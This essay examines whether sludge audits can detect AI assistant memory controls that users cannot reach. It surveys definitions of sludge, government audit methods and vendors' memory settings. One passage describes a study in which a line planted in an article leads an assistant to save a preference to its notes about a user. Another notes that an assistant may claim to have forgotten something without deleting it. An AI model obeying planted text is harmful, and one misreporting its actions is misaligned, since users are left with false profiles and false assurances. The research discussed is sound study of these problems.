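# Sludge audits of AI assistant settings: can friction measures show that users cannot reach a control?

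## Sludge, buried controls and what an audit would have to detect

A sludge audit is a structured study of a process that people struggle to complete. The auditor lists the steps and measures the time, effort and strain each one involves. Governments run these audits on public services, and researchers have run them on commercial websites, often to compare how hard it is to leave a service with how hard it is to join. AI assistants are a newer case. Many now build a profile of each user, and their makers offer settings to correct, delete or reset it. A help page can describe such a setting accurately even though hardly anyone who needs it ever reaches it. It is an open question whether a sludge audit can detect this problem.

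Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, which announced a feature that lets the Gemini assistant draw on a user's other Google data, includes an example that shows why users might need a setting to correct an assistant's assumptions. Hundreds of photos from a golf course might lead Gemini to assume that the user loves golf, when the user goes there because of a son they love. Google advises telling the assistant so. Suppose that a different assistant doesn't retain the correction and keeps including golf in holiday plans and gift ideas. The parent looks for the stored belief. The control exists, but it is four menus down, on a page labelled "Context sources", and the parent gives up after trying "Privacy" and then "Data".

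The parent wanted to change a learned preference, which is anything an assistant has stored or inferred about a user and uses to shape later answers. Users state some of these preferences outright, and the assistant infers others. For example, Google's *Building Personal Intelligence* describes Gemini answering a request for restaurants near a hotel by searching the user's recent emails for the trip and checking past reservations for signs of what the user loves. Memory, the feature that carries these preferences between conversations, takes several forms, which do not all have the same controls.

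People want stored preferences removed for various reasons. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of how AI companions should use memory, one participant described being treated as "introverted" in every situation despite sometimes being outgoing. Another did not want a passing mood stored for more than a week, if at all. Even a correct preference can do harm when the model applies it where it does not belong. MediaPost reports that Google calls the model's tendency to misapply personal inferences in this way "tunnel vision".

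The most difficult cases are those the user cannot see. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) compares answers to the same question, with the same saved facts, and changes only the preferences the assistant attributes to the user. It finds that stored preferences can make the assistant leave out information the user needed for a decision, without telling them. Some of these preferences did not come from the user. In one condition, the user asks for a two-line summary of an article that contains a line addressed to AI assistants, and the model may save the preference planted in that line to its notes about the user.

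### What counts as sludge

The economist Richard Thaler introduced the term "sludge" to behavioural science in a short editorial, *Nudge, not sludge* (2018). He and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had earlier popularised "nudge" as a term for arranging choices so that people decide better by their own standards, with every option still open. Thaler used "sludge" for the reverse, "nudging for evil", which makes wise decisions harder. In *Sludge Audits*, Sunstein (2020) defined sludge more narrowly as excessive or unjustified friction, such as paperwork, that takes people's time or money, frustrates them and may keep them from things they need.

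Sunstein counts friction as sludge only when it is excessive, and he excludes prices and outright bans. He classes cooling-off periods and prompts asking whether people really want to delete a file as helpful nudges, because they slow people down for their own good. He also accepts privacy and security as reasons for a burden. The maker of an assistant can defend friction on either ground. A confirmation before an irreversible wipe of all memories is easy to justify, and so is a password prompt in front of a page that lists everything the assistant has stored about someone.

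Other writers define sludge differently. Newall (2022), in *What is sludge?*, compares several competing definitions, including one that Stuart Mills proposed in 2020. For Mills, a nudge lowers friction and a sludge raises it, whether or not the change helps the person. A supermarket that moves healthy food to the front nudges shoppers towards it and also adds sludge to buying everything else. Mills then needs further terms to separate helpful changes from unhelpful ones.

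Newall wants sludge to be the opposite of a nudge, covering any technique that leaves people worse off by their own judgment. His best example involves no extra friction. Gambling sites offered customers a dropdown menu of monthly deposit limits that ran up to £100,000, and when the Behavioural Insights Team replaced the menu with an empty box, average limits fell by 40%. He thinks a definition limited to friction misses cases like this and adds little to the old advice to make things easy.

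Shahab and Lades (2021), in *Sludge and transaction costs*, define sludge as whatever in the design of a choice leads people to experience transaction costs. In economics, these are the costs of getting an exchange done, apart from the cost of producing the goods. For sludge, they may be costs of searching, of evaluating the options, of carrying out a decision, or of stress and humiliation. Working out whether sludge does more harm than good requires a separate calculation that includes the benefits to everybody involved.

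Researchers still disagree about how to define sludge. In *Sludge, transaction benefits, and cognitive institutions*, Frolov (2026) proposes a value-neutral definition that covers the wider rules and institutions as well as the user's screen. He compares narrower audits to cosmetic repairs. *A Better Nudge Definition for Behavioral Public Policy* (2026) argues that the steady supply of terms to replace or supplement "nudge" has only added to the field's confusion.

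The dispute matters in practice for an auditor of assistant settings. An assistant might ask "are you sure?" once before it deletes everything it remembers. By Mills's 2020 definition the prompt is sludge, because it slows the choice. Shahab and Lades would ask whether users feel it as a burden, Newall whether it leaves them worse off by their own judgment, and Sunstein whether it adds more friction than the risk of a mistaken deletion justifies. All of them could agree on the measurement, which is one extra screen and perhaps two seconds.

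An audit can measure friction, but calling it sludge takes a further judgement, since whether friction is excessive "is a normative question", as Sunstein says. His 2020 definition suits the audit of a setting best because it separates measuring friction from judging it and requires the auditor to justify the judgement. But the definition doesn't cover a memory feature that is on by default and easy to turn off, because such a feature involves almost no friction. Anyone who objects to that default has to do so on other grounds.

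### Where dark patterns differ

Sludge overlaps heavily with dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users towards choices that serve the provider at the users' expense. *Dark patterns and sludge audits* (Mills, Whittle and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a website that hides its "cancel subscription" button. The user knows what to do, but the barrier wears down their will to do it. A designer would call the hidden button a dark pattern, and a behavioural scientist would call it sludge.

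They still warn against using the two terms interchangeably. Dark patterns exist only in online interfaces, whereas people also meet sludge in queues and on paper forms. Dark patterns also include forced action, where the user cannot avoid a demand, as when a service refuses to open an account for anyone who rejects part of its terms. An assistant that made memory a condition of use would be another example. It would have no off switch, so an auditor could not count the steps to reach one. Some dark patterns also work by removing friction, such as a bright "accept all" button that makes it very easy to agree.

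Intent is harder to detect than friction. In Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels*, Thaler says sludge has two marks, "Friction and bad intentions". Sunstein disagrees about the second, writing that institutions also impose sludge inadvertently, and that although deliberate sludge is morally worse, the clueless kind can be particularly harmful. His view is the workable one for assistant settings, because an auditor can't tell from outside why a control is hard to reach. A memory page may be four menus down because somebody wanted it there or because three redesigns each pushed it a level deeper, and the route is the same length either way.

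### Five conditions for effective access

A buried control is a setting that exists but that most people who want its effect do not find or cannot complete. Its opposite is effective access, which depends on five conditions:

1. The user knows or suspects that the control exists. Someone who takes an answer to be complete has no reason to open the settings, and the silent omissions in *Remembered as Brief* produce answers of just that kind.
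2. The user finds it. The authors of an audit of commercial AI agents, *FORGETMENOT* (2026), deleted Copilot's memories with a "delete all" option under "manage memories" in the personalisation settings. They knew what they were looking for. A parent annoyed about golf has to guess first that the trouble counts as personalisation.
3. The user can operate it. That means understanding what the options do, choosing the right one and getting to the end of the steps.
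4. The user can tell that it took effect. Without a sign of success, people may repeat the task, give up on a control that worked, or trust one that did not.
5. It does take effect. *FORGETMENOT* uses the term "internal memory" for memories that the deletion controls open to users do not reach.

Users can drop out at each stage of reaching a control, and these losses compound. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of the users who want a change suspect that a control exists, half of those find it, and 90% of those who find it complete the steps. Then only 27% (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9) of the users who want a change succeed. The control is buried, but a test that starts on the settings page would record only the 90% completion rate.

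Friction measures cover only some of the ways a control can fail users. Searching for a control and operating it both involve costs as Shahab and Lades define them, so a sludge audit should detect those problems. It may miss people who don't know the control exists, because someone who never starts looking spends no time and makes no clicks. Friction measures also would not reveal that a control does nothing. A large, well-labelled "forget this" button could score very well on every measure of effort and still have no effect on later answers.

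An auditor also cannot rely on asking people whether they would manage to reach a control. Sunstein recounts an experiment by Tasoff and Letzler on mail-in rebates, in which participants estimated a chance of about 80% that they would claim within 30 days, but only 31% did. Telling them how few earlier participants had claimed made no difference, and neither did two reminders. Removing a page that they had to print and sign raised the rate to about 54%. These percentages will not carry over to memory settings, but the experiment is a good reason to observe what people do instead of asking them to predict it, and to take a single awkward step seriously.

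### Missed controls and false alarms

A sludge audit can fail in two ways. It can miss a buried control by passing a setting that most people who want to use it cannot reach. It can also raise a false alarm, either by flagging a setting that those people reach well enough or by treating well-justified friction as a fault.

If an audit fails to detect that users cannot reach a control, they are left with a wrong profile and the provider has a finding that the control is available. False alarms use up regulators' limited time and pressure designers to remove confirmations and identity checks that protect users from their own mistakes and from other people with access to their phones.

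Existing methods are open to both errors. Mills and colleagues audited 14 online services with a clicks ratio, the number of clicks needed to join divided by the number needed to leave, and treated a ratio below one as a warning. In their first audit, Twitter took 17 clicks to join and 8 to leave, so it passed. They concede that such a pass may hide real problems, because a service that is tedious to join can still manipulate people who try to leave. They also doubt that joining and leaving should take equal clicks in every sector.

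Automation does not yet solve the problem. *ManipulationDetect* (Mills, Mills and Sunstein, 2025) describes a browser plug-in that sends screenshots of a web page to a language model and asks it to identify 40 design techniques. In a trial on 60 commercial websites in the UK, the plug-in scanned each page twice. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the overlap between the two scans was 0.86 for reference pricing, such as a struck-out old price, but only 0.25 for "creating friction". The trial followed shoppers from the landing page to the basket, which was a poor place to look for friction because retailers have every reason to keep that journey smooth. It also did not compare the tool's findings with a human auditor's. The low figure may also arise because friction often lies in the route between pages, which a screenshot of one page does not capture.

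An auditor can always miss fewer buried controls by wrongly flagging more accessible ones, or the reverse. Flagging every control more than two clicks deep will catch most of the buried ones, but also many that users find easily. To know how many of each, the auditor needs independent evidence of which controls users cannot reach, and inspecting the design will not supply it. Shahab and Lades insist that one has to observe how people interact with a design before saying that it contains sludge. They add that experts tend to miss the problems non-experts run into. This applies to professional settings auditors, who soon become experts themselves.

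## How governments carry out a sludge audit

The government of New South Wales, Australia, has one of the most developed methods for auditing sludge. Its Behavioural Insights Unit piloted the method in 2020 and has since trained other departments to use it. The OECD later helped governments elsewhere to try it. Most of these audits cover licences, benefits and appointments, but much of the procedure would also work for an AI assistant's memory setting.

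The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *Reducing sludge in complaint-handling* (2026) sets out seven steps. Auditors map the process, collect data about it, estimate how long each part takes, score how easy each part is, check who the process excludes, analyse the results and design improvements. They then repeat the audit to measure what changed.

The fullest worked example is in *BI topics* (2023), a recorded session from BETA, the Australian federal government's behavioural research unit. New South Wales offers free health and development checks for children up to age five. About 90% of families attend the first check, but fewer than 10% attend the one at age four. A team from the state's customer service and health departments audited the process to find out what was deterring families.

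### Mapping the journey

The team listed everything a parent or carer does to get a child to a check, 38 behaviours in all, and grouped them into eight phases. The resulting map starts when somebody decides to use the service and ends when they get it or drop out. Unlike an ordinary journey map, it includes the mistakes people make along the way, as Alex Galassi of the New South Wales unit explains in BETA's *Sludge and complex consumer choices* (2022). Governments in other countries that adopted the method also listed the actions people take to find the service, according to the OECD's *Spotting the sludge*.

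For memory settings, a map drawn in this way would record the parent's visits to "Privacy" and "Data" before they gave up on removing golf, which a map that began on the "Context sources" page would miss. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit now tells auditors to include "invisible behaviours" as well, which for this parent might mean stopping to wonder whether a belief about golf counts as data. But all of these maps begin with a decision to act, so they leave out anyone who never starts looking.

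### Estimating time and putting a price on it

Auditors next estimate the time each step takes. Parents spent about 60 minutes of active time looking up the details and calling to try to book a health check. They could then wait up to nine days for the clinic to call back. The team recorded active time and waiting time separately, and suspected that the wait was causing people to drop out later in the process.

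A single average can mislead when users differ. The OECD's *Reducing friction in public services* describes a team that used ranges when it estimated how long a form would take people who have difficulty living independently. Another team drew a separate map for each kind of user.

An audit can take an hour or two if the data already exist, or a few weeks if the team has to gather them. A quick audit relies heavily on what staff believe about their own service. Chan and Wong (2023), in *Using Behavioural Insights to bust Sludge and support our clients*, warn colleagues about the "curse of knowledge". Staff who know a service well will probably underestimate the friction a newcomer faces.

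The auditors then put a dollar value on the time that the customer and the government spend. When the unit audited applications for a home builder's licence, it found applicants spent 26 hours on average, ten of them collating documents. At an illustrative $40 an hour, that comes to $1,040 for each applicant. A figure like this helps a manager justify spending on a fix.

The same calculation is almost useless for a settings page because it measures only lost time. A user who searches for three minutes and gives up has lost $2 of time at that rate, but has also failed to remove the unwanted memory. Even one extra click can matter. Chan and Wong report that the UK tax authority raised response rates by 20% when its letters sent people straight to a form instead of to the website that held the form.

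### Scoring a step

The time a step takes does not show how hard it is, so auditors also rate each step on a "sludge scale", a rubric written for one type of behaviour. *Spotting the sludge* gives "gather documents" and "navigate website" as examples of these types. By 2022 the unit had 80 scales. In Galassi's example, somebody opens a form, and the auditor picks the scale for forms and chooses a level from 1 to 5.

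The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit advises agencies to put the link to a complaint form in a prominent place, mark it with an icon and make sure the form works on a phone. If 5 is the easiest score, an auditor rating the step "find the complaint form" might give 5 to a form that meets all three conditions, 3 to one that works well but is two pages down under an obvious heading, and 1 to one that people can find only by using the site's search box. An auditor could rate "find the memory page" in much the same way.

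In the health-check audit, the team averaged the scores for each phase on a ten-point scale, where a lower score meant a more difficult phase. The early phases had the lowest scores. Cancelling or rescheduling was also very difficult, which may explain why some parents didn't turn up.

Average scores can mislead because a user has to get through every step. If nine steps score 10 and one scores 1, the average is 9.1, which looks excellent even if most people give up at the low-scoring step. For a buried control, the lowest score is more informative than the average.

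The unit also has a one-page version, Sludge Finder Mini, for people who have never done an audit. Users write down the steps of a process, how easy each one is and how long it takes. In BETA's *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, Galassi recalls public servants turning to their neighbours in disbelief at how many steps they ask customers to complete.

Sludge audits have no agreed set of things to score. *Seeing Sludge* proposes a scorecard that rates process, communication and inclusivity, as a starting point for organisations to adapt. The New South Wales scales rate one behaviour at a time, so a bad score shows which part needs work. Scores still depend on who gives them, so the NSW Behavioural Insights Unit recommends asking outsiders to lodge a test complaint and then say how easy the form was to find.

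### Who is hit hardest, and what to fix

Auditors check separately for barriers that affect some people more than others. Chan and Wong list embarrassment, anxiety, distrust and exclusion as reasons people may avoid even an efficient process. The health-check researchers found that parents in the most vulnerable families in the study feared what a check might reveal and how staff would see them if a problem emerged. Estimates of how long the process takes would not have identified these families.

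Wording alone can keep people from getting assistance. *Spotting the sludge* cites American researchers who changed a notice to say that staff would "help you determine" eligibility, rather than that staff would decide it. With less stigmatising language of this kind, more Black and African-American households took up rental assistance.

Once it had the scores, the health-check team chose three problems to work on: booking took about a week, information about the service was hard to find, and nobody reminded parents about later checks. In two days, the team produced five prototypes, including a script for nurses, text-message reminders and a fridge magnet with a checklist.

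The team then tested versions of these on parents, whose reactions it had not foreseen. Parents found a magnet in government blue so off-putting that they said they wouldn't book. They were happy to tick off appointments in squares but not in circles. The map and the scores had shown where the problems were, but the team had to test with real users to learn which remedies worked.

### The kinds of cost an audit measures

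Researchers divide the burden on users in different ways. Shahab and Lades separate search, evaluation, implementation and psychological costs. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* uses "psychological costs" for the whole group, which it divides into search, decision, cognitive and emotional costs. Cognitive costs are the mental effort it takes to meet requirements, such as understanding complex information or contacting support.

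Atzori (2025), in *Measuring Administrative Friction*, keeps the four categories of Shahab and Lades and adds red-tape costs, which come from excessive, rigid or redundant rules. The categories match only roughly:

| What the user has to do or bear | Shahab and Lades | OECD | Atzori | Possible example in a memory setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what to do and where | Search | Search | Search | Trying "Privacy" and "Data" before "Context sources" |
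| Choose between options | Evaluation | Decision | Evaluation | Working out whether to delete a memory or switch memory off |
| Carry out the choice | Implementation | Cognitive | Implementation | Deleting entries one at a time |
| Cope with the feelings it causes | Psychological | Emotional | Psychological | Worrying that useful memories will go too |
| Comply with pointless rules | None | None | Red tape | Entering a password again for every entry |

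For assistant settings, the most useful distinction is between search and other kinds of friction, because a test that starts on the right page doesn't measure search. Red tape is harder to use as a category, because an auditor has to decide that a rule is excessive before counting the friction it causes, and that judgement should come after the measurement.

Atzori also criticises earlier audit models, including Shahab and Lades's, which has five phases: break the process into actions, choose a method, recruit participants, ask the right questions and communicate the benefits. Atzori objects that this model gives auditors no specific metrics, no way to decide which sludge to tackle first and no threshold for excessive friction, and that it doesn't systematically use Shahab and Lades's own four types of cost.

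He credits audits by the Pakistan Institute of Development Economics with measuring real processes, but faults them for treating every lost hour as equally valuable. An hour may cost a shopkeeper more at a busy time than a quiet one, and average wages say little about what an hour is worth to a student or a retired person. He proposes instead to make the cost of lost time depend on four things:

OC = f(T, V, S, C)

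Here OC is the opportunity cost, T is the time the process takes, V is the value of that time to the person, S is whether they can delegate, delay or combine the task, and C is how urgent the task is. For an employed person, he multiplies the time by the person's hourly wage and by one plus an "urgency multiplier". With a wage of $30 and a multiplier of 0.5, a two-hour process costs 2 × $30 × 1.5 = $90.

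This deals with urgency, but it still prices an employee's time at their wage, even though Atzori points out that salaried workers often lose no pay while doing paperwork. He accepts that organisations would have to set values such as the multiplier to suit local conditions.

Atzori's complaint about missing metrics applies less to the New South Wales method, which he does not discuss, because that method has standard measures and a procedure for ranking problems. His complaint about thresholds does apply. A manager can use a score of 2 out of 5 to decide where to look first, but not to judge whether the friction is excessive. Atzori offers his own test for when to remove a step.

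### What the audits have achieved

New South Wales has carried out over 110 sludge audits, more than 30 of them on regulation. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit reported some of its first results in *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*. Changes to the state's "Free Trees" programme cut the time customers spent on the process by 73%, which the unit valued at $213 an order. After the builder's licence audit, the team rewrote the instructions and letters, and follow-up enquiries fell by 32%.

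Bookings and attendance at the children's health checks rose by 24%, or by 30% after allowing for a change in the birth rate. Nurses also began offering to book the next appointment on the spot. The team had expected about a quarter of parents to accept, but 89% did.

One audit found a problem that counting steps might have missed. Customers who forgot their password could request a one-time code or reset the password, and most took the code because it was the default. The code was quicker at the time but took more of their time in the end. The NSW Behavioural Insights Unit's *The world's first sludge-a-thon to eliminate sludge and improve customer experience* reports that 22% more customers chose a reset once the team made it the default, saving seven minutes each. The parent who is tired of golf faces a similar choice, since telling the assistant "not golf" again is quicker than looking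 for the setting.

It is easy to credit sludge audits with improvements that came from other changes. At Heritage NSW, the state agency that regulates historic places and Aboriginal sites, the share of permits issued on time rose from 40% in 2022 to the target of 90% in 2024, but that followed a reorganisation and new technology, before the agency turned to sludge audits. Its first audit examined how councils refer development applications to it for advice, and led to automation that cut processing time by 41 hours. The agency has since completed 11 audits and has seven more under way.

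All of these are before-and-after figures, and the accounts describe no control group. Factors unrelated to the audit can change the results, as when adjusting for the birth rate moved the result by six percentage points. Teams also tend to pick processes that are going badly, and some of those would have improved anyway. The health-check project introduced its changes together, so nobody can say how much the magnet contributed.

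The unit has also run a stronger test, a randomised trial described by Chan and Wong, in which it sent 75,000 reminder letters for cervical screening to compare four new versions with the standard one. The audit results are good evidence that the method finds things worth fixing, but weaker evidence of how much the fixes achieved.

Governments can also use the data for benchmarking. Ten teams from across the state government audited their complaint processes at the same time and compared how long customers spent at common points, such as filling in the form or waiting for an answer. The times varied widely. A slow team could copy a faster one or decide that there was a good reason its own process took longer. Such comparisons partly make up for the missing threshold, but they would not reveal a problem if all ten processes were equally bad.

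Sixteen governments from 14 countries tried the method in the first International Sludge Academy, which the OECD ran with New South Wales. *Fixing frictions* presents ten of their audits as case studies. The Brazilian team studied why people gave up on recovering their government login. Near the end of the process, users saw a message that gave the wait as 48 hours, when it was actually under 30 minutes. Counting steps or timing the system would not have revealed this fault, because it was in the wording of the message.

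The OECD drew nine principles from the Academy. Under these principles, governments should consider whether an audit is appropriate, follow a set method, fit it to the team's capacity and use a tool to record the data. Auditors should allow for journeys that aren't linear, consider equity throughout, and use interviews, visits and surveys to challenge their own assumptions. Governments should then act on the results, evaluate progress and build the wider arrangements that prevent sludge. New South Wales helped to write the principles, so they are advice from practitioners, not an independent evaluation.

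### What the method assumes

The method assumes that the owner wants to fix the process, that the service has a single version, that the process has an end users can see, and that users know what they want. All four assumptions fail, to different degrees, when outsiders audit an AI assistant.

Galassi tells teams that an audit may not be worth doing unless they can make changes. Her colleague Eva Koromilas says government's interests mostly align with its customers', and Chan and Wong call the sludge they see in government mostly unintentional. A company that sells a personalised assistant has reasons to want the assistant's memories of its users to be correct, but also to want them kept. An outside auditor can't order a redesign and usually can't see the company's records of where users gave up.

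Outside auditors lack the owner's help, but Atzori recommends them because staff share the habits of mind that produced the sludge. At Heritage NSW, a staff member from another team tried to nominate an item for the state heritage register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate, even with an insider's access to information. An outside auditor of an assistant can still map the route to a control, time it, and recruit people to try it.

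The assumption that there is only one version is easier to correct. Teams in the Academy drew different maps for different users, and an auditor could map the phone app and the website separately. But an assistant's maker may move a control between the audit and the report, or show different menus to different accounts.

It matters more that people can see when a task is finished. A builder applying for a licence knows the process is over when the licence arrives, but the end of a government process can also be unclear. Revenue NSW, the state's tax and fines agency, found that customers thought it was still handling complaints that staff had marked as closed, so it told staff to say clearly when they had finished. If a map of the steps for deleting an assistant's memory ends at the confirmation message, it would count the task as a success even if the assistant's later answers don't change.

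The last assumption, that users know what they want, causes the most harm if it is wrong. People who apply for a builder's licence know that licences exist. Parents may forget about health checks, but the government knows roughly how many children are eligible, so it could see attendance fall from 90% to under 10%. With an AI assistant, nobody outside the company, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how many users would remove a false belief stored about them if they knew it was there.

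## Choosing the control and defining success

Asking an assistant to "forget my old job" has no clear start and end for an auditor to measure between, as a builder's licence application does. The job may appear in a saved note, a profile, a dozen past chats and a CV attached to an email, and a control that clears one of these can leave the others in place. The auditor therefore has to find where the information is before choosing a control to test, and then define the task's endpoint as the exact state of the system that would count as forgetting.

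### Where an assistant keeps what it has learned

Assistants can hold information about a user in six places.

Saved entries are short notes, such as "works as a dental nurse". Users have the most control over these, because they can read and delete each note separately.

A background profile is a description of the user that the assistant writes and updates from many conversations. Users can usually read a summary of it and type in corrections, but the summary may leave out some of what the assistant uses.

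To retrieve information from past chats, the assistant searches old conversations for relevant passages and adds them to the text the model reads before answering. *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Anthropic's main help page for these features, explains that these searches appear in the conversation as they happen. Retrieval doesn't use a stored note that the user could correct, so the user has to delete the chats that mention the old job or turn off the search.

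Custom instructions are directions that users write themselves, such as "always give me vegetarian recipes". They rarely surprise users, though people forget old ones.

The assistant can look up information in connected apps, such as email and photo services, when it needs to. Users can correct or delete this information in the app itself, or disconnect the app. Google warns that after someone deletes an email or a photo, Gemini's answers may not change for days.

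If a company trains on its users' chats, some of what they wrote may influence later models. Nobody can search a model's weights, the numbers it acquires in training, for a detail such as a user's old job, so users get an opt-out instead. Microsoft says in its instructions for the older Copilot app that opting out excludes future conversations from training. It offers no way to withdraw a conversation it has already used.

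The usual controls are as follows, though no assistant offers every one of them to every user:

| Where the information is | View | Correct | Delete | Switch off | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saved entries | Yes | Usually | One at a time | Yes | One button in Claude and Copilot |
| Background profile | As a summary | By typing a correction | In part | Yes | ChatGPT clears what the summary shows |
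| Past chats | Yes | No | Yes | Usually | By deleting the whole history |
| Custom instructions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | By clearing the text |
| Connected apps | In the app | In the app | In the app | By disconnecting | By disconnecting them all |
| Model weights | No | No | No | For future training | No |

### The controls in late 2026

OpenAI has rebuilt ChatGPT's memory twice since it launched the feature in April 2024. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which announced the latest version, ChatGPT at first wrote notes only during a conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that curates memories from past chats. In 2026 it made a much more capable version of that process the basis of the whole system, starting with paying users in the United States. The process also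 updates memories over time, so "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip. Users can read and correct a summary of their memories and say which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

A synthesised memory is harder to audit than a saved entry because it can change between sessions without anyone editing it. If the user's old job has disappeared from the summary, the auditor needs to know whether the user's deletion or a routine update removed it.

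OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists the memory controls under Settings, then Personalization, then Memory. The controls there "may include" Memory, Reference saved memories, Reference chat history, Memory summary, Manage and Saved memories, depending on the user's plan, region, platform and workspace. Two people who follow the same instructions can therefore find different switches. Turning off Reference saved memories also turns off Reference chat history, but turning off Reference chat history leaves saved memories in place.

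Switching Memory off does not delete past chats. If the user later switches it back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. A separate option, "Delete and turn off memory", clears the information shown in the summary but does not delete the chats either. "Don't mention this again" reduces future references to a remembered fact but leaves its source in place, although the option's position beside the fact might suggest that it does more.

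Claude's memory is easier to inspect. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has added topics to memory during chats since August 2026, instead of summarising conversations afterwards. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. When they switch memory off, they choose between pausing it, which keeps everything for later, and resetting it, which permanently deletes everything, including project memories. A separate switch controls whether Claude may search past chats. Deleting a chat does not remove the memory entries that came from it, so users who clear their chat history may wrongly think they have cleared Claude's memory too. Anthropic gives two routes to these controls because some accounts have an older settings layout. A few business customers still have the previous memory system.

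Gemini got a comparable page only in November 2026. Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page* (2026) reports that some users had previously complained on Google's developer forum that they could not edit or delete individual saved memories. But an older Google help page, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, described edit and delete buttons for information that users had asked Gemini to save, so the complaints may have concerned other memories, or accounts without those buttons.

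Gemini's new Memory summary sorts what it has learned into categories and lets users change it directly or by typing a request. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, points out that Gemini still has no dedicated option to delete its memory. To remove everything, users have to disable Memory, delete their chats and turn off Keep Activity, the setting that stores Gemini conversations in a Google account.

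Official eligibility rules also don't reliably predict who has the page. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* that Google limits it to adults in the United States who pay for a Google AI plan and use Gemini in English. But she found it working on a free account outside the United States, in desktop and phone browsers, though not in the latest mobile app. An auditor using the app on that account would have recorded the control as missing, even though it was available in a browser on the same phone.

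Copilot's memory controls differ by version. In the app that Microsoft released on 18 August 2026, users open Settings, then Personalization, and select Manage next to "Saved memories". They can then delete entries one at a time or press "Delete all memories". Turning off the "Saved memories" switch does not delete existing entries. Microsoft says that turning off personalisation and memory in the older app makes Copilot forget its memories of the user's conversations. A user who learned the old behaviour could switch memory off in the new app and reasonably, but wrongly, believe that the entries had been deleted.

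Microsoft tells users of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version built into its office software, that to remove something completely they must delete the saved memory and then separately clear what Copilot has inferred from past chats. They can clear those inferences by switching off "Chat history personalization" or by contacting their IT administrator. If they switch the setting back on within 30 days, Copilot restores the deleted memories.

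### Entries that users did not ask for

People are less likely to use any of these controls if they don't know what the assistant has stored. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how ChatGPT's saved entries were created. It used ChatGPT records that 80 regular users had obtained under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated for research. The records contained 2,050 memory entries, from 65 of the 80 participants.

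The researchers traced each entry to the user's message just before it and searched that message for words such as "remember", "save", "add to memory" and "forget". They detected a request in 84 cases, or 4%. ChatGPT had created or changed the rest without a detected request. The detected requests came from only 25 participants, so 40 of the 65 people with entries had apparently never asked for any of them.

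A keyword search will miss some requests. The trigger words listed in the paper are all English, although 48 of the 80 participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. But even if the search had missed four out of every five requests, the true number would be 420, and ChatGPT would still have saved about 80% of the entries without being asked. That share is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that saving an entry depends on strong cues, unless ordinary conversation often contained such cues.

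Dash and colleagues used a language model to classify the entries and found that 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. They also judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had said. Most people would therefore find their own entries broadly accurate, and might want some of them deleted because they are accurate. An audit that tests only whether users can correct errors would leave these people out.

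The 96% figure does not measure how many entries users were unaware of, because people can notice an entry they never requested. Claude, for example, shows a notice each time it saves something on a sensitive topic, if the user has allowed it to store such topics. The data also come from ChatGPT's saved entries, not from the memory OpenAI introduced in 2026. But that newer memory depends even less on explicit requests, so there is little reason to expect users to know more about its contents.

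Users may therefore not know there is anything to correct, so an audit should include the task of finding out what the assistant has stored before any deletion task. In ChatGPT, opening the summary would not be enough to complete this task, because OpenAI says the summary can omit details that are less relevant, unsuitable for it, or derived from sources that it does not display individually.

### From a wish to a task

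A user who says "Make it forget my old job" could want at least four things: the assistant to know about their new job, the assistant to stop mentioning the old one, the company to stop holding the information, or no memory feature at all. Each wish needs a different control. For example, deleting the old job does little for a user who wants career advice that fits their new one, and a user who was dismissed and wants no record of the job needs more than a correction.

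Suppose that the user wants the job out of ChatGPT's memory but wants to keep everything else. An auditor could write the task like this:

- Account: a personal ChatGPT Plus account belonging to an adult in the United States, in English, on the website, with the 2026 memory system on and the memory summary visible.
- Starting state: the summary says that the user is a dental nurse. Twelve chats mention the job, one saved entry records it, and a CV in the user's file library lists it. The summary also contains five unrelated facts.
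- Starting screen: a new, empty chat.
- Endpoint: neither the summary nor the saved entries mention the job, and the five unrelated facts are still there.

The available controls depend on the account details, so a result for this user is weak evidence about a free account in Germany or an employee's account in a company-managed workspace. Specifying the starting state lets another auditor repeat the test. It also helps keep auditors from testing deletion on an account with a single memory and concluding that it is just as easy for somebody with two years of chats.

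The task starts in a chat because users notice the problem there, and because this lets the audit include routes outside the settings. OpenAI and Anthropic both let users tell the assistant, in an ordinary message, to forget something. If that works, it may be the easiest control, and an auditor who went straight to the settings menu would miss it. The auditor should decide in advance whether such a request counts, and should still check the result against the endpoint, because an assistant can reply "I've forgotten that" without deleting anything.

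The five unrelated facts catch controls that remove more than the user wanted, which would pass if the auditor checked only whether the target fact was gone. A user can remove an old job from Claude's memory by resetting all of it, but they lose everything else stored there. Google's March 2026 instructions for removing a fact that Gemini had learned from a connected app told the user to delete every chat containing the fact and disconnect the whole app. Somebody who wanted Gemini to forget one email would have lost its help with all the others.

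### How the endpoint changes the result

Switching memory off, deleting an entry and deleting the source chats are three different tasks, even though users may call all of them "making it forget". For the dental nurse, ChatGPT's own instructions lead to these results:

| Endpoint | What the user has to do | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Memory is off | Turn off one switch | The 12 chats, from which ChatGPT may build new memories if the user turns Memory on again |
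| The entry is gone | Delete the job from the summary and the saved entries | The 12 chats and the CV |
| The source chats are gone | Find and delete 12 chats | The separate saved entry and the CV |

To remove the job from every place, the user has to make 15 separate changes. They have to clear it from the summary, delete the saved entry, delete the CV, and find and delete 12 chats, including any they archived. An auditor who chose "Memory is off" as the endpoint would correctly report a task that takes seconds, while another who tested the same account on the same day but chose complete removal could correctly report a long and error-prone one.

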